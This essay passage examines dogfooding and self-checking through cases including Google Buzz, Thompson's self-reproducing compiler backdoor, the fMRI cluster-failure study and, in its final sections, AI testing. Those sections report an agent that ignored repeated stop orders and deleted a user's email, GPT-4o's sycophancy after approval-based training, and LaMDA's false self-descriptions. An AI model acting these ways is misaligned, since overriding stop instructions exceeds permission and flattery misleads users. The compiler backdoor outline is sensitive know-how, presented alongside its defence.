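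When the changes did not work together, nobody had a new build to use. A Microsoft engineer on the team recalled that after it grew to a couple of hundred people, it often went days without a good build. The team tried giving each group its own hour to submit changes. It also tried shaming people, and a photograph shows the engineer wearing goat horns. Neither approach worked, and Cutler eventually moved into the build laboratory to direct it himself.

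The team ranked faults by severity. The worst, called "showstoppers", could crash a computer or destroy data. The team might repair a less serious fault, postpone the repair or find a way around the problem. In the last week of April 1993 it fixed 1,132 faults and found 713 new ones that were serious enough to fix. Repairs often caused new faults, so managers checked the total every morning. Zachary's figures do not separate the faults that programmers met in their daily work from those that testers or customers found, so they don't measure how much dogfooding contributed.

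Customers noticed problems that the programmers had not solved after eighteen months of using NT themselves. In September 1992 Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates, had to announce that NT would miss its planned year-end release. Potential customers who had previewed it had told him that it was too slow, needed too much memory and had not been shown to run existing Windows programs. The programmers may well have known that NT was slow, but many of them were comparing it with OS/2, which they were glad to leave, while customers were comparing it with the Windows they already had. The programmers also did not need desktop publishing software to write an operating system, and in May 1993, shortly before the release, the popular publishing program PageMaker still would not print from NT in some circumstances.

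The programmers' preferences also affected which version of NT they used. NT had to run on both Intel and Mips processors, and Cutler wanted the two versions treated equally. The programmers were so eager for the latest Intel code that they persuaded the chief builder to split the build in two, but Cutler overruled him the next morning. Left to themselves, the programmers would probably have used the Mips version much less.

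### Faults that daily use reveals

Dogfooding is good at finding recurring crashes, delays and small annoyances. About three weeks before releasing CityDesk, a program for making websites, the programmer Joel Spolsky took it home and tried to build a site with it. His company had already tested it by opening every menu to see if it worked. In a passage quoted in Coding Horror's *The Difficulty of Dogfooding*, he says that within a minute he found faults the menu tests had missed and that made it impossible to go on.

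Spolsky could also fix what annoyed him. In Joel on Software's *What is the Work of Dogs in this Country?* (2001), he describes writing a routine that cut the time it took to import a page from a day to about half a minute. He thought it was almost free of errors until a colleague imported some other websites and found about ten that Spolsky's own use had not revealed. Some of those sites had pictures with question marks in their names, which web addresses allow but file names do not.

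Using a product also helps people decide which faults matter most. A half-second delay may look trivial to someone who reads about it in a report but has not sat through it fifty times in a day. Baron (2012), who worked on the Firefox browser at Mozilla, argues that managers learn from their own experience which problems they must fix before a release and which can wait. Engineers also notice and repair small faults in the code they are working on.

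Hall saw engineers at Digital avoid their own product. The company sold customers a complex file system, the software that stores and retrieves files, but didn't use it on any of the machines its engineers depended on. When someone asked why, the answer was "What if the file system lost data?" Hall also tried to install a new program just before it went to outside testers, and found that its installation script could never have run from beginning to end. The engineer had made "one little change" after testing it.

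Faults in unfinished software can disrupt the staff's own work. In Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2011), Raymond Chen explains that the Windows team often ran an unfinished version of the company's email server on an unfinished version of Windows. If the email server exposed a fault in Windows, the whole Windows division might be unable to send email until someone found the cause. Chen found these failures frustrating but thought they were the purpose of the exercise, because customers would otherwise have suffered them.

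### Why staff are unusual users

A programmer who uses her own product every day gradually makes it more comfortable for herself. In *The Trouble with Dog Food*, Gilman (2006) points out that this is a problem if she is unlike the intended users, as she usually is. She knows which button to avoid and what an obscure error message means, so she may no longer notice either. If she also helped choose the design, and it rests on a wrong assumption about what people want, her own use will probably seem to confirm that assumption.

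A company's needs can also differ from those of its customers. When Microsoft tried out its tools for programming teams on its own teams, Coffee (2006), in *Dog Food Doctrine Deserves Debate*, doubted that tools suited to a software giant would suit businesses that worked quite differently. A commenter on Shostack + Friends Blog's *Pay for your own dog food* recalled the opposite problem at a 200-person company, which had to run its website on a product designed for sites as large as CNN's. The website was expensive to build and hard to change, and the commenter thought the effort did nothing to improve the product. Some software is even harder for its makers to use, such as Hall's examples of programs that fly a Boeing 747 or control a robot for brain surgery.

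Staff who use only their company's tools may not know that better ones exist. Buytaert's *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism* quotes a passage from Harrison's essay in which he said that new engineers who had used other tools often faced pressure to agree that those tools were inferior. Harrison remembered a manager who boasted that nobody at his company had read anything in years that was not marked as the company's confidential material.

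People under that kind of pressure may also keep quiet about faults, just as Medicinalco's scientists may have found it hard to refuse its drugs. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Employees can sometimes protest by not using the product. Dunne and Malone's *Social dogfood* cites a leaked memo in which Yahoo's chief executive complained that only 25% of employees were willing to use Yahoo Mail for work. A company that studied only the complaints of that 25% would miss the others' reasons for refusing.

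### Google Buzz

On 9 February 2010 Google launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail. To fill the network from the start, Google automatically connected people with those they emailed most often, and it made these connections public by default. Tessler (2011) reported for the Associated Press, in *Google reaches privacy settlement with FTC*, that a person's frequent contacts could include ex-spouses, doctors, employers and recruiters.

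The people someone writes to most are not necessarily friends. An anonymous blogger quoted by Digital Trends used her private account to write to her boyfriend and mother, and said there was "a BIG drop-off" between them and her other most frequent contacts. Exposing these connections could be dangerous for some people. Princeton CITP's *Google Buzzkill* quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov, who said that if he worked for the Iranian or Chinese government, he would immediately search Buzz for activists' unknown connections.

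Google had tested Buzz on its employees before the launch. According to CNET's *What Google needs to learn from Buzz backlash* (2010), the testing began with the design team and gradually expanded to more staff. The product manager, Todd Jackson, told BBC News (2010) that feedback from 20,000 employees "isn't quite the same" as letting Gmail's users try the product. Google had skipped its Trusted Tester programme, in which employees' friends and families try new products in confidence. An unnamed source told CNET that some outsiders had evaluated Buzz in Google's usability laboratory. A short laboratory visit might not have shown them what Buzz did with their own contacts.

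CNET suggested that the failure may have happened because nobody raised the privacy problem, Google did not ask the outsiders about it, or its engineers heard the concern and dismissed it. If nobody noticed the problem, Google needed different testers, but more testers would not have helped if the engineers dismissed the warning. Google's Bradley Horowitz told eWeek that he would not have predicted the outcome, which is weak evidence that no strong warning reached him.

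In PRIVACY Forum's *The Google Buzz Launch* (2010), the privacy campaigner Lauren Weinstein speculated that employees may have missed the problem because they shared information so freely with one another that they forgot people elsewhere keep parts of their lives separate. Another possible explanation is that staff tried Buzz mainly with their work accounts, where most of their frequent contacts would have been colleagues. Either explanation would make the employees' mistakes strongly correlated, so 20,000 testers would have been little better at finding the problem than 200.

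Ordinary use was also unlikely to reveal some of the faults. On launch day, Gmail showed users two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that some people who clicked "Nah" were enrolled in parts of Buzz anyway, and that "Turn Off Buzz" did not fully remove people. An employee who wanted to try Buzz had no reason to click "Nah". Finding the fault required declining Buzz and then checking what strangers could see.

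Google held a staff meeting that Friday, and over the weekend its engineers changed the settings so that people approved their connections themselves. People familiar with the meeting told CNET it was full of "strong feelings". Employees were traditionally free to say anything at these weekly meetings, so fear of speaking up probably doesn't fully explain the failure. According to ITPro's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt*, Jackson said that users were "rightfully upset", while Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, stressed that nobody had been hurt. Schmidt could hardly have known that, because any harm depended on who had seen the lists and what they did next.

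The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the FTC a week after the launch. In March 2011 Google agreed to settle charges that it had deceived users and broken its own privacy policy, in which it had promised to ask for consent before using their information for a new purpose. Google did not admit breaking the law. The settlement barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before sharing their information in ways that broke earlier promises. Google also had to set up a privacy programme to look for risks in new and existing products, and hire an independent assessor to check it every two years for twenty years. The FTC had never required a company to adopt such a broad privacy programme.

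In a statement printed with the FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011), Commissioner Thomas Rosch agreed that Google had deceived people but objected that the consent rule went further than the promise Google had broken. The rule covered every Google product, and he worried that officials might use it to put pressure on Google's competitors. The FTC made the settlement final that October by a vote of four to none, and Google closed Buzz in December. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle another FTC case, this one over what it had told users of Apple's Safari browser about privacy.

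### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence for dogfooding is anecdotal. Adam Moskowitz, writing for the computing association USENIX, described a group in which everyone had to run the latest version of its operating system. He wrote that he "can't prove" this improved the software, but it did make the staff more willing to believe users' bug reports, because they had usually hit the same bugs themselves. Dunne and Malone mention that Schmidt and the economist Hal Varian credited Gmail's success to months of use by most of Google's employees. But Google also tested Buzz on its employees, so the two cases are weak evidence of how often the method works.

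In one of the few studies with numbers, Dunne and Malone examined about 2,000 faults recorded over 22 months in 2015 and 2016 in an online system for messages and meetings. Customers found 81% of the faults that came to light after release, far more than the company's staff did. This comparison may understate the value of dogfooding, because there may have been many more customers than staff, and the count excludes faults that staff found and repaired before release. Almost all the faults customers found were ordinary faults in what the software did. They found very few of the performance faults and none of the security faults, which suggests that everyday use is a poor way to look for security problems, whether the users are customers or staff.

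*Lessons from Four Years of PHONELAB Experimentation* (2019) describes a network of smartphones that the researchers ran for other scientists' experiments. They recommended that the developers of such a network take part in it and receive experimental changes first, as they had done themselves. They believed from experience that developers who needed the system for their own research had stronger incentives to improve it. Neither they nor Dunne and Malone compared similar products made with and without dogfooding, which would be necessary to measure the benefit.

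### Outside testers and other checks

Defenders of dogfooding reply that it was never meant to replace other tests. Cook calls it a great idea but "no substitute for usability testing", and adds that a company making consumer software should at least have outsiders and its own sales and accounting staff use it. Baron says its purpose is to inform the team building the product. Anthony Vallone, an engineer answering readers' questions on a Google (2014) testing blog, said that for the few products its staff did not use, the company relied on ordinary testing, outside volunteers and public feedback. This is a fair reply to the complaint that staff are not typical users, but Google did not follow that advice with Buzz, and a company can easily assume that 20,000 employees represent the public, especially when it is in a hurry.

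Companies have added several checks to dogfooding. Vallone said that when Google's staff find a fault through daily use, its engineers extend their regular tests to cover it, so that finding it again does not depend on luck. One of his readers proposed "cat fooding", or making staff use competitors' products as well. Another company had its staff pay for their own accounts by credit card, which let them feel the price as a customer would.

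Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave employees simulated people to test with instead of their own accounts. By August 2023 about 21,000 employees had used one, according to *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (2024). A simulated person can have friends and interests that an employee does not. But employees wanted content that was meaningful to them, so Meta let them choose their simulated person's interests. This probably made the tool more pleasant to use, but it also brought back some of the employees' own tastes.

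Many teams now use dogfooding only as a first step. In interviews for *User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (2024), developers described trying a new feature themselves, or asking family and friends to try it, to catch obvious errors. They then released it to customers and watched how people used it, ready to change or withdraw it if something went wrong. Horowitz defended Buzz similarly, telling Silicon UK that a social product should develop in dialogue with its users rather than in secret. This approach works for problems that engineers can repair the next day, such as a slow page or a confusing menu, but it did not help Gmail users whose contacts strangers had already seen.

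## Programs that hide their own errors: compilers and analysis code

Gmail's users noticed within days that Buzz had exposed their contacts, but users can't notice some faults because the program's output looks normal and nobody can check it by eye. A compiler can pass such a fault on to its own later versions, and a program that analyses scientific data can produce wrong results from good measurements for years.

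### A fault with no trace in the source

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, a long string of numbers that is very hard to read. People who want to know what a program does therefore usually read its source code. This works only if the compiler translated the source faithfully.

Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates. To build a new version, they run the old executable on the new source code. A fault in the old executable can therefore pass to the new one even if it appears nowhere in the source.

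*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, starts with a harmless example. In the programming language C, "\n" stands for a new line, and the compiler has to replace it with the right number. That number does not appear in the compiler's source code, where the rule is in effect that "\n" means "\n". This works because an earlier version of the compiler, which already makes the substitution, compiles the new one.

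Suppose a programmer wants to add "\v" for a vertical tab. The old compiler will reject it as meaningless, so she first writes the tab's character code, 11, in the source code and builds a new executable. She can then replace the 11 with "\v". From then on the compiler handles vertical tabs correctly, although the number 11 is nowhere in its source. But if she had typed 12 by mistake, the final source code would be identical, and every later version would inherit the 12.

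Thompson then showed how to do this on purpose. He altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second alteration that put both into the new executable whenever the compiler compiled itself. After building the altered compiler once, he could delete both alterations from the source, and the login program would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere". He concluded that people cannot trust code they did not "totally create" themselves, however carefully they read it.

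*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) recounts that Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already described the idea in 1974, in a security study for the US Air Force. Accounts differ on what happened when Thompson tried it at Bell Labs. Wheeler writes that Thompson fooled another group there, which never found out. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, says that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte every time it compiled itself. The notes are a weak source, but a small mistake in the hidden code could well have caused this growth.

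Criminals have attacked compilers too. In 2009 researchers discovered Win32.Induc, a virus that infected compilers for the Delphi language, and every program those compilers then produced carried the virus.

### Compiling twice

Developers often test a compiler by having it build itself several times and checking that the last two executables are identical. This "bootstrap test" catches many accidental faults, because a compiler that mistranslates part of itself may produce a copy that behaves differently. But it would miss the mistaken 12 and Thompson's alterations, because every build would reproduce them. For such faults, the test is no better than Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge against beliefs she got from the gauge.

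Wheeler developed a better test in his doctoral dissertation, building on a short message that the programmer Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. He called it diverse double-compiling. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second, unrelated compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, there are three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. Call the result the first copy.
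2. Compile the same source code again, this time using the first copy. Call the result the second copy.
3. Compare the second copy with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

Comparing the first copy with the suspect executable would be no use, because two good compilers will turn the same source code into different bits. The two programs should still behave alike, just as two compiled versions of a program that adds 2 and 2 will both print 4. They should therefore produce identical output when they compile the same thing. The suspect compiler reproduces itself when it compiles its own source, so the first copy should produce an exact duplicate of the suspect compiler when it compiles that source.

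The comparison detects the mistaken 12. The unrelated compiler correctly translates "\v" as 11, so the first copy also uses 11 and writes it into the second copy. The suspect executable contains 12, so it doesn't match the second copy. Thompson's alterations would also cause a mismatch, because they were in the old executable and neither copy came from it.

Wheeler proved formally that, under certain assumptions, if the two files match, the suspect executable does what its source code specifies. The source code itself could still be harmful, so someone has to read it, but that is far easier than reading an executable.

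One assumption is that the build is repeatable, meaning that the same compiler produces exactly the same file from the same source each time. Many builds are not, for instance because the compiler writes the date into the file or because nobody recorded the developers' settings. Wheeler therefore recommends first checking that the suspect compiler can reproduce itself. He compares this check to an experimental control, because without it a mismatch might mean only that the build was not repeatable.

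The method also assumes that the unrelated compiler doesn't have the same fault. If its makers had also typed 12, the files would match and the error would go undetected. There is some reason to worry about such correlated errors. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

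Wheeler replies that those programs had to agree on a million different inputs, whereas in his method the unrelated compiler has to handle only the source code of the compiler under test. Two compilers might share an ordinary error, but they are very unlikely to contain the same elaborate alteration by accident. An attacker could put it in both, but would have to know which compiler the tester was going to use, and the tester can repeat the check with a third. The argument is convincing for sabotage, Wheeler's main concern, but weaker for ordinary errors.

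The unrelated compiler only has to compile this one piece of source code correctly. It can be slow, produce slow programs and lack most of the features that programmers want. It can even contain faults that don't affect the result, and any other fault will usually cause a mismatch, which prompts someone to investigate. A crude compiler may be the best choice, because a short program is easier to verify.

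Developers don't simply switch to the compiler they trust, because it may be too slow for everyday work. Using it for everything would also let an attacker succeed by corrupting that compiler alone, whereas the double check forces an attacker to corrupt both.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used. The method exposed a deliberate alteration in one of the others, a small compiler. While testing a small C compiler, he also found an ordinary defect in how it handled certain 8-bit numbers.

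### Five papers and one program

Scientists often write their own software to process data, and few people outside the laboratory run it. Geoffrey Chang of the Scripps Research Institute studied the shapes of proteins in cell membranes. His group fired X-rays at protein crystals and used the scattered rays to calculate a map of the electrons, which shows where the atoms are. He published a series of prominent papers and received a presidential award for young researchers.

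In September 2006 Swiss researchers published a paper in *Nature* that cast serious doubt on a structure Chang's group had described in 2001. Chang investigated and found that a program written in his own laboratory had swapped two columns of data (*A Scientist's Nightmare*, *Science*, 2006). The X-ray measurements came in pairs, and the calculation depended on the small difference within each pair. Swapping the columns reversed the sign of every difference and inverted the map. According to the retraction, quoted in the blog post *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*, the program was not part of a conventional data-processing package.

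In *Retraction* (December 2006), Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew three papers from *Science*. Gawrylewski reported in *The Scientist* that two papers in other journals would also be retracted. The error had spread because the group had used the same program on several proteins. All five papers depended on the same two swapped columns, though to a reader they looked like a strong record from a leading laboratory. Running the program again would have produced the same inverted maps, but a trial run on a protein with a known structure would probably have revealed the swap.

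Other laboratories had evidence against the structures before the Swiss paper appeared. The biochemist Gregory Petsko, quoted in *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007), wrote that several scientists had been unable to publish results because the results seemed to contradict Chang's. He knew of at least one who had lost a grant for a similar reason. These results could have been an independent check on the structures, but reviewers apparently judged them by whether they agreed with the structures.

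Some commentators thought the reviewers of Chang's own papers should have caught the error. The blog post defends them by arguing that reviewers have to take a lot on faith. They can check whether a method is sound and spot a simple miscalculation, but they can't be expected to catch a swap inside a program they never see.

### Brain scans with nothing to find

Like Chang's private program, a program with thousands of users can hide an error for years. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The software divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes called voxels and tests each one for activity. If a researcher tests 100,000 voxels, and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about 100 will seem active even if none are. The software therefore applies a correction that is supposed to keep the chance of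 any false alarm in the whole brain to 5%.

One popular correction tests clusters of voxels. The researcher sets a first threshold and keeps only the voxels that pass it. The software then tests whether the remaining voxels form a bigger cluster than chance would produce. This test requires an estimate of how closely the noise in one voxel resembles the noise in nearby ones. The three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, modelled this resemblance as fading with distance along a bell curve. In real brains it fades more slowly, so noise alone forms bigger clusters than the software allowed for.

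Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) pointed out in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* that developers had mostly tested these methods on simulated scans. Simulated noise is rarely as complicated as noise from a living person. If a simulation also uses the bell curve, the test is circular, because the software will pass whether or not data from real brains follow the curve.

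The three researchers instead used real scans from 499 healthy people who had lain in a scanner with no task to do. They analyzed each scan as if the person had been alternating between a task and rest, for example every 30 seconds. They then drew people at random, split them into two groups and used the software to test whether the groups' brains had responded differently to the task. Because there was no task and the groups were random, any difference was a false alarm. In other runs they tested for a response in a single group. They ran about 3 million of these analyses with different settings and counted how often the software reported an effect.

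*Cluster failure* (2016) reported the results. Working software should have raised a false alarm in about 5% of the analyses. With a loose first threshold, which lets through one voxel in a hundred by chance, the cluster method typically raised one in 20% to 40% of analyses, and in 70% with the worst combination of settings. With a stricter threshold of one in a thousand, it typically raised one in 5% to 15%. When the software tested voxels one at a time, it raised too few false alarms, if anything.

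The researchers also tried a permutation test, which doesn't rely on the bell curve. It shuffles people's group labels thousands of times and records how big a cluster arises by chance in those scans. Its false-alarm rate was close to 5% in comparisons between two groups.

All three packages shared the faulty assumption, so a careful scientist who analysed her data with each of them could have found the same false cluster three times. Similarly, Chang's structures were all wrong in the same way, and a compiler with Thompson's alterations reproduces itself perfectly. Checking for consistency could not reveal these errors. Finding them required something that did not share them, such as an unrelated compiler, another laboratory's protein or a set of scans with no real effect to find.

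The scans also helped reveal an ordinary bug. AFNI produced more false alarms than the other packages in some tests, so the researchers examined its code and found a mistake that had been there for 15 years. The bug was a minor part of the problem, though it got a lot of news coverage. In one example, fixing it reduced the false-alarm rate from 31.0% to 27.1%.

### Corrections and replies

*Cluster failure* originally stated that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the number ever published. Thomas Nichols, one of its authors, regretted this and calculated a better figure in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He estimated that 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, that 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, that 79% of those used clusters, and that 24% of those used the loose threshold. That left about 3,500 papers. The journal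 first declined to print a correction, on the grounds that it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. Another 13,000 papers had apparently not corrected for multiple tests at all, which may be a bigger problem.

By then newspapers had reported the larger number. In *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, Brown and Behrmann (2017) thought the overstatement might have damaged the field. Their letter introduced an exchange in which Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" and objected to the emphasis on the 70% figure. They argued that most results were much lower and that even the permutation test had reached 40% in some single-group analyses. Eklund and colleagues agreed that quoting the highest rate had given "a too pessimistic view".

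Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the cluster method fails only with a loose threshold, and that this was already well known. It was evidently less well known among the software's users. FSL's default threshold was loose, while SPM's was strict. In a sample of about 480 studies that Nichols used for his estimate, 53 of the 68 that used FSL had a threshold of one in a hundred or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 that used SPM. Many researchers probably just accepted the default.

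Another objection was that the scans might have contained a real pattern for the software to detect. People in a scanner are never doing nothing, and their brain activity might all have changed in the same way at the same moments, for instance at the start of the scan. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) tested this with new invented tasks, including one whose timing varied randomly from person to person, and found that the false-alarm rates did not fall.

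But the objection was partly right. In the scans from Oulu in Finland, the researchers found signals from a large vein at the top of the head that happened to rise and fall with the pretended task, so even data with a known answer can need checking. These signals explained why the permutation test had done badly when it looked for a response in a single group. They cancel out in a comparison of two groups because the vein affects both. After the researchers removed such signals from the scans and allowed for decreases as well as increases in activity, the permutation test's false-alarm rate fell to about 5%. FSL's standard cluster method still raised too many false alarms on the cleaned scans.

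Nobody knows how many published findings are wrong. Effects that barely passed the old test might be noise, though strong ones would survive a better analysis. Kessler and colleagues reanalysed some real task data and judged that nearly all the clusters found with the strict threshold were trustworthy. With the loose one, they consistently trusted only clusters for which the software had calculated a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000. Eklund and colleagues doubted that this cut-off would work for other studies and preferred to rerun each analysis on the original scans, which few laboratories had shared.

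Stanford's centre for reproducible neuroscience pointed out that the field had taken more than twenty years to discover the flaw, and could do so only because some researchers had put their scans online. The shared scans also made the repairs quicker. Cox and colleagues downloaded them, repeated part of the test and added a permutation test to AFNI.

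## What AI researchers learn and miss by using AI themselves

The researchers who tested brain-scan software knew that the correct result was to find nothing. Nobody knows the correct answer to whether a chatbot has feelings or flatters people too much, so AI researchers also talk to these systems, give them real work and treat what they notice as evidence. This way, they can find problems that nobody thought to write a test for. But a chatbot's answers depend on how people talk to it, and the researcher who judges the answers has usually written the questions too.

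### Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots. According to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), he had signed up to find out whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. Chatting suits this task because anyone can read a reply and judge whether it insults a religion. Lemoine also tried to make LaMDA adopt personalities that Google had ruled out, such as a murderer, but the closest he got was an actor who had played a murderer on television.

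Lemoine was also a Christian mystic priest, and he noticed that LaMDA's replies about religion sometimes turned to its own rights and personhood. He said in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022) that he continued the conversations "just for my own personal edification" until LaMDA told him that it had a soul.

In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, written with an unnamed collaborator (Lemoine, 2022). Most of it is an interview with LaMDA. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google "to know that you're sentient" and asked whether that was true, and LaMDA's answer began with "Absolutely". He then asked what they could discuss to "show off your version of sentience". Later he explained that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that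 LaMDA was a person.

These questions made a yes likely whether or not LaMDA was sentient. A language model continues a text plausibly, and Lemoine's questions had framed the text as an interview with a sentient machine. In *Interview with a squirrel*, a post on her blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane asked similar leading questions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. It answered as a squirrel, and also as the Chicago River, describing how it enjoyed being green on St Patrick's Day. Shane pointed out that GPT-3's training data probably included many online examples of how people expect a conscious AI to talk.

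Lemoine asked LaMDA how he could tell that it really had the feelings it described. LaMDA answered that its code contained variables for keeping track of emotions, and Lemoine replied that checking was not that easy. But he could check some of its other statements, and they were false. LaMDA had listed time with friends and family among its pleasures, and Lemoine had noticed that it often described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. When he asked why, it said it was trying to empathise. He had found that LaMDA's statements about itself were unreliable, and his only explanation for this came from LaMDA.

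Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the Google executives who reviewed and dismissed Lemoine's claims, gave a simpler explanation in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* LaMDA has no life story, but its developers wanted sensible and specific answers, so when someone asks about its favourite island, it has to make up an answer.

Lemoine and his collaborator also assembled the interview from nine conversations over two days, shortening them, reordering some exchanges and editing some of their own questions. They marked the edits to their questions, didn't change LaMDA's wording and linked to the full transcripts, so their colleagues could check what had been cut. But anyone who read only the memo saw the passages that best supported the case for sentience.

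Tiku got a different answer when she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. The reply was that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had answered like the robot she seemed to want. He was probably right, but the same explanation applies to the answers he got. If we take a yes to show that LaMDA is sentient but blame a no on how someone asked, we have what Titelbaum would call a no-lose investigation, in which no answer can count against the theory.

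Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) reports that Google also said hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because most of those people were probably not asking about sentience, and an engineer with private suspicions had reason to keep quiet, since Lemoine said that a vice president had laughed at him.

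Lemoine answered that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" for six months about what it wanted. But one person asking similar questions would tend to get similar answers. He also told Tiku that he knew a person when he talked to one. He said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and then tried to prove it with experiments. Google put him on leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

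The interview doesn't prove that LaMDA lacked feelings either. As the memo pointed out, there is no accepted theory of sentience to test a machine against. Lemoine's method worked for detecting prejudice because the evidence was in the text, but he could not learn from the text alone whether LaMDA felt anything.

### The update that felt off

Three years later OpenAI made the opposite mistake by trusting its measurements over its testers' impressions. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

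Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran scored tests of its mathematics, coding and other skills, as well as its personality and safety. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. Experienced staff talked to the model too, a step OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". The test scores were generally good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch checks tested for flattery, so OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a vague complaint, and it released the update.

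The users' approval was poor evidence because OpenAI had also used approval to train the model. In this kind of training, the developer scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. The user trial then counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down again. If flattery wins approval, it raises the score in both training and the trial, so both checks were prone to the same error.

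The testers knew OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave, which discourages flattery, and they spent a long time with each new model. A user who hears that her business plan is brilliant may not know that the model praises bad plans too, but someone who tries many different requests is more likely to notice the pattern.

Even so, no tester explicitly reported the flattery, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they object to almost every update, an objection is weak evidence of a problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks. That is fair in hindsight, but one correct warning doesn't show that vibe checks are reliable. OpenAI could test their reliability by recording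 each tester's verdict before a release and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for flattery to its launch checks and promised to hold back a model over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. This might help, but the volunteers may like chatbots more than most users do.

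### The toy inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on a small computer at her home and could read and delete her email. For weeks she had tried it on a test inbox, where it suggested what to remove and waited for her approval. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of what followed.

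The agent began deleting old messages in bulk. Yue told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, the last time in capitals, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says that Yue lost her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete her emails.

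Yue said the problem was that her real inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The user's instructions, the emails the agent has read and the results of its commands all take up space in it. When the window is nearly full, the software has a model summarise the session, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent may have no other record of it. Yue said that the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

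The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction. Weeks of success there showed that the agent would obey an instruction it could still read, but not what it would do after losing one. In The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue admits that the weeks of success had made her overconfident and calls it a "rookie mistake".

Compaction may not be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the agent continuing after Yue told it to stop. She had deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find, but said in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she might have missed one.

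### Testing the explanation

One incident cannot show how often compaction causes this kind of failure, so *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created it 100 times. The researchers told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software compacted it into a summary. The researchers then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions.

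The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in only 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary had kept the instruction. This supports Yue's explanation, although the researchers used a different model, and her agent might have behaved differently. With a failure rate of 30%, a careful user who tried two long sessions would have about an even chance of missing the fault.

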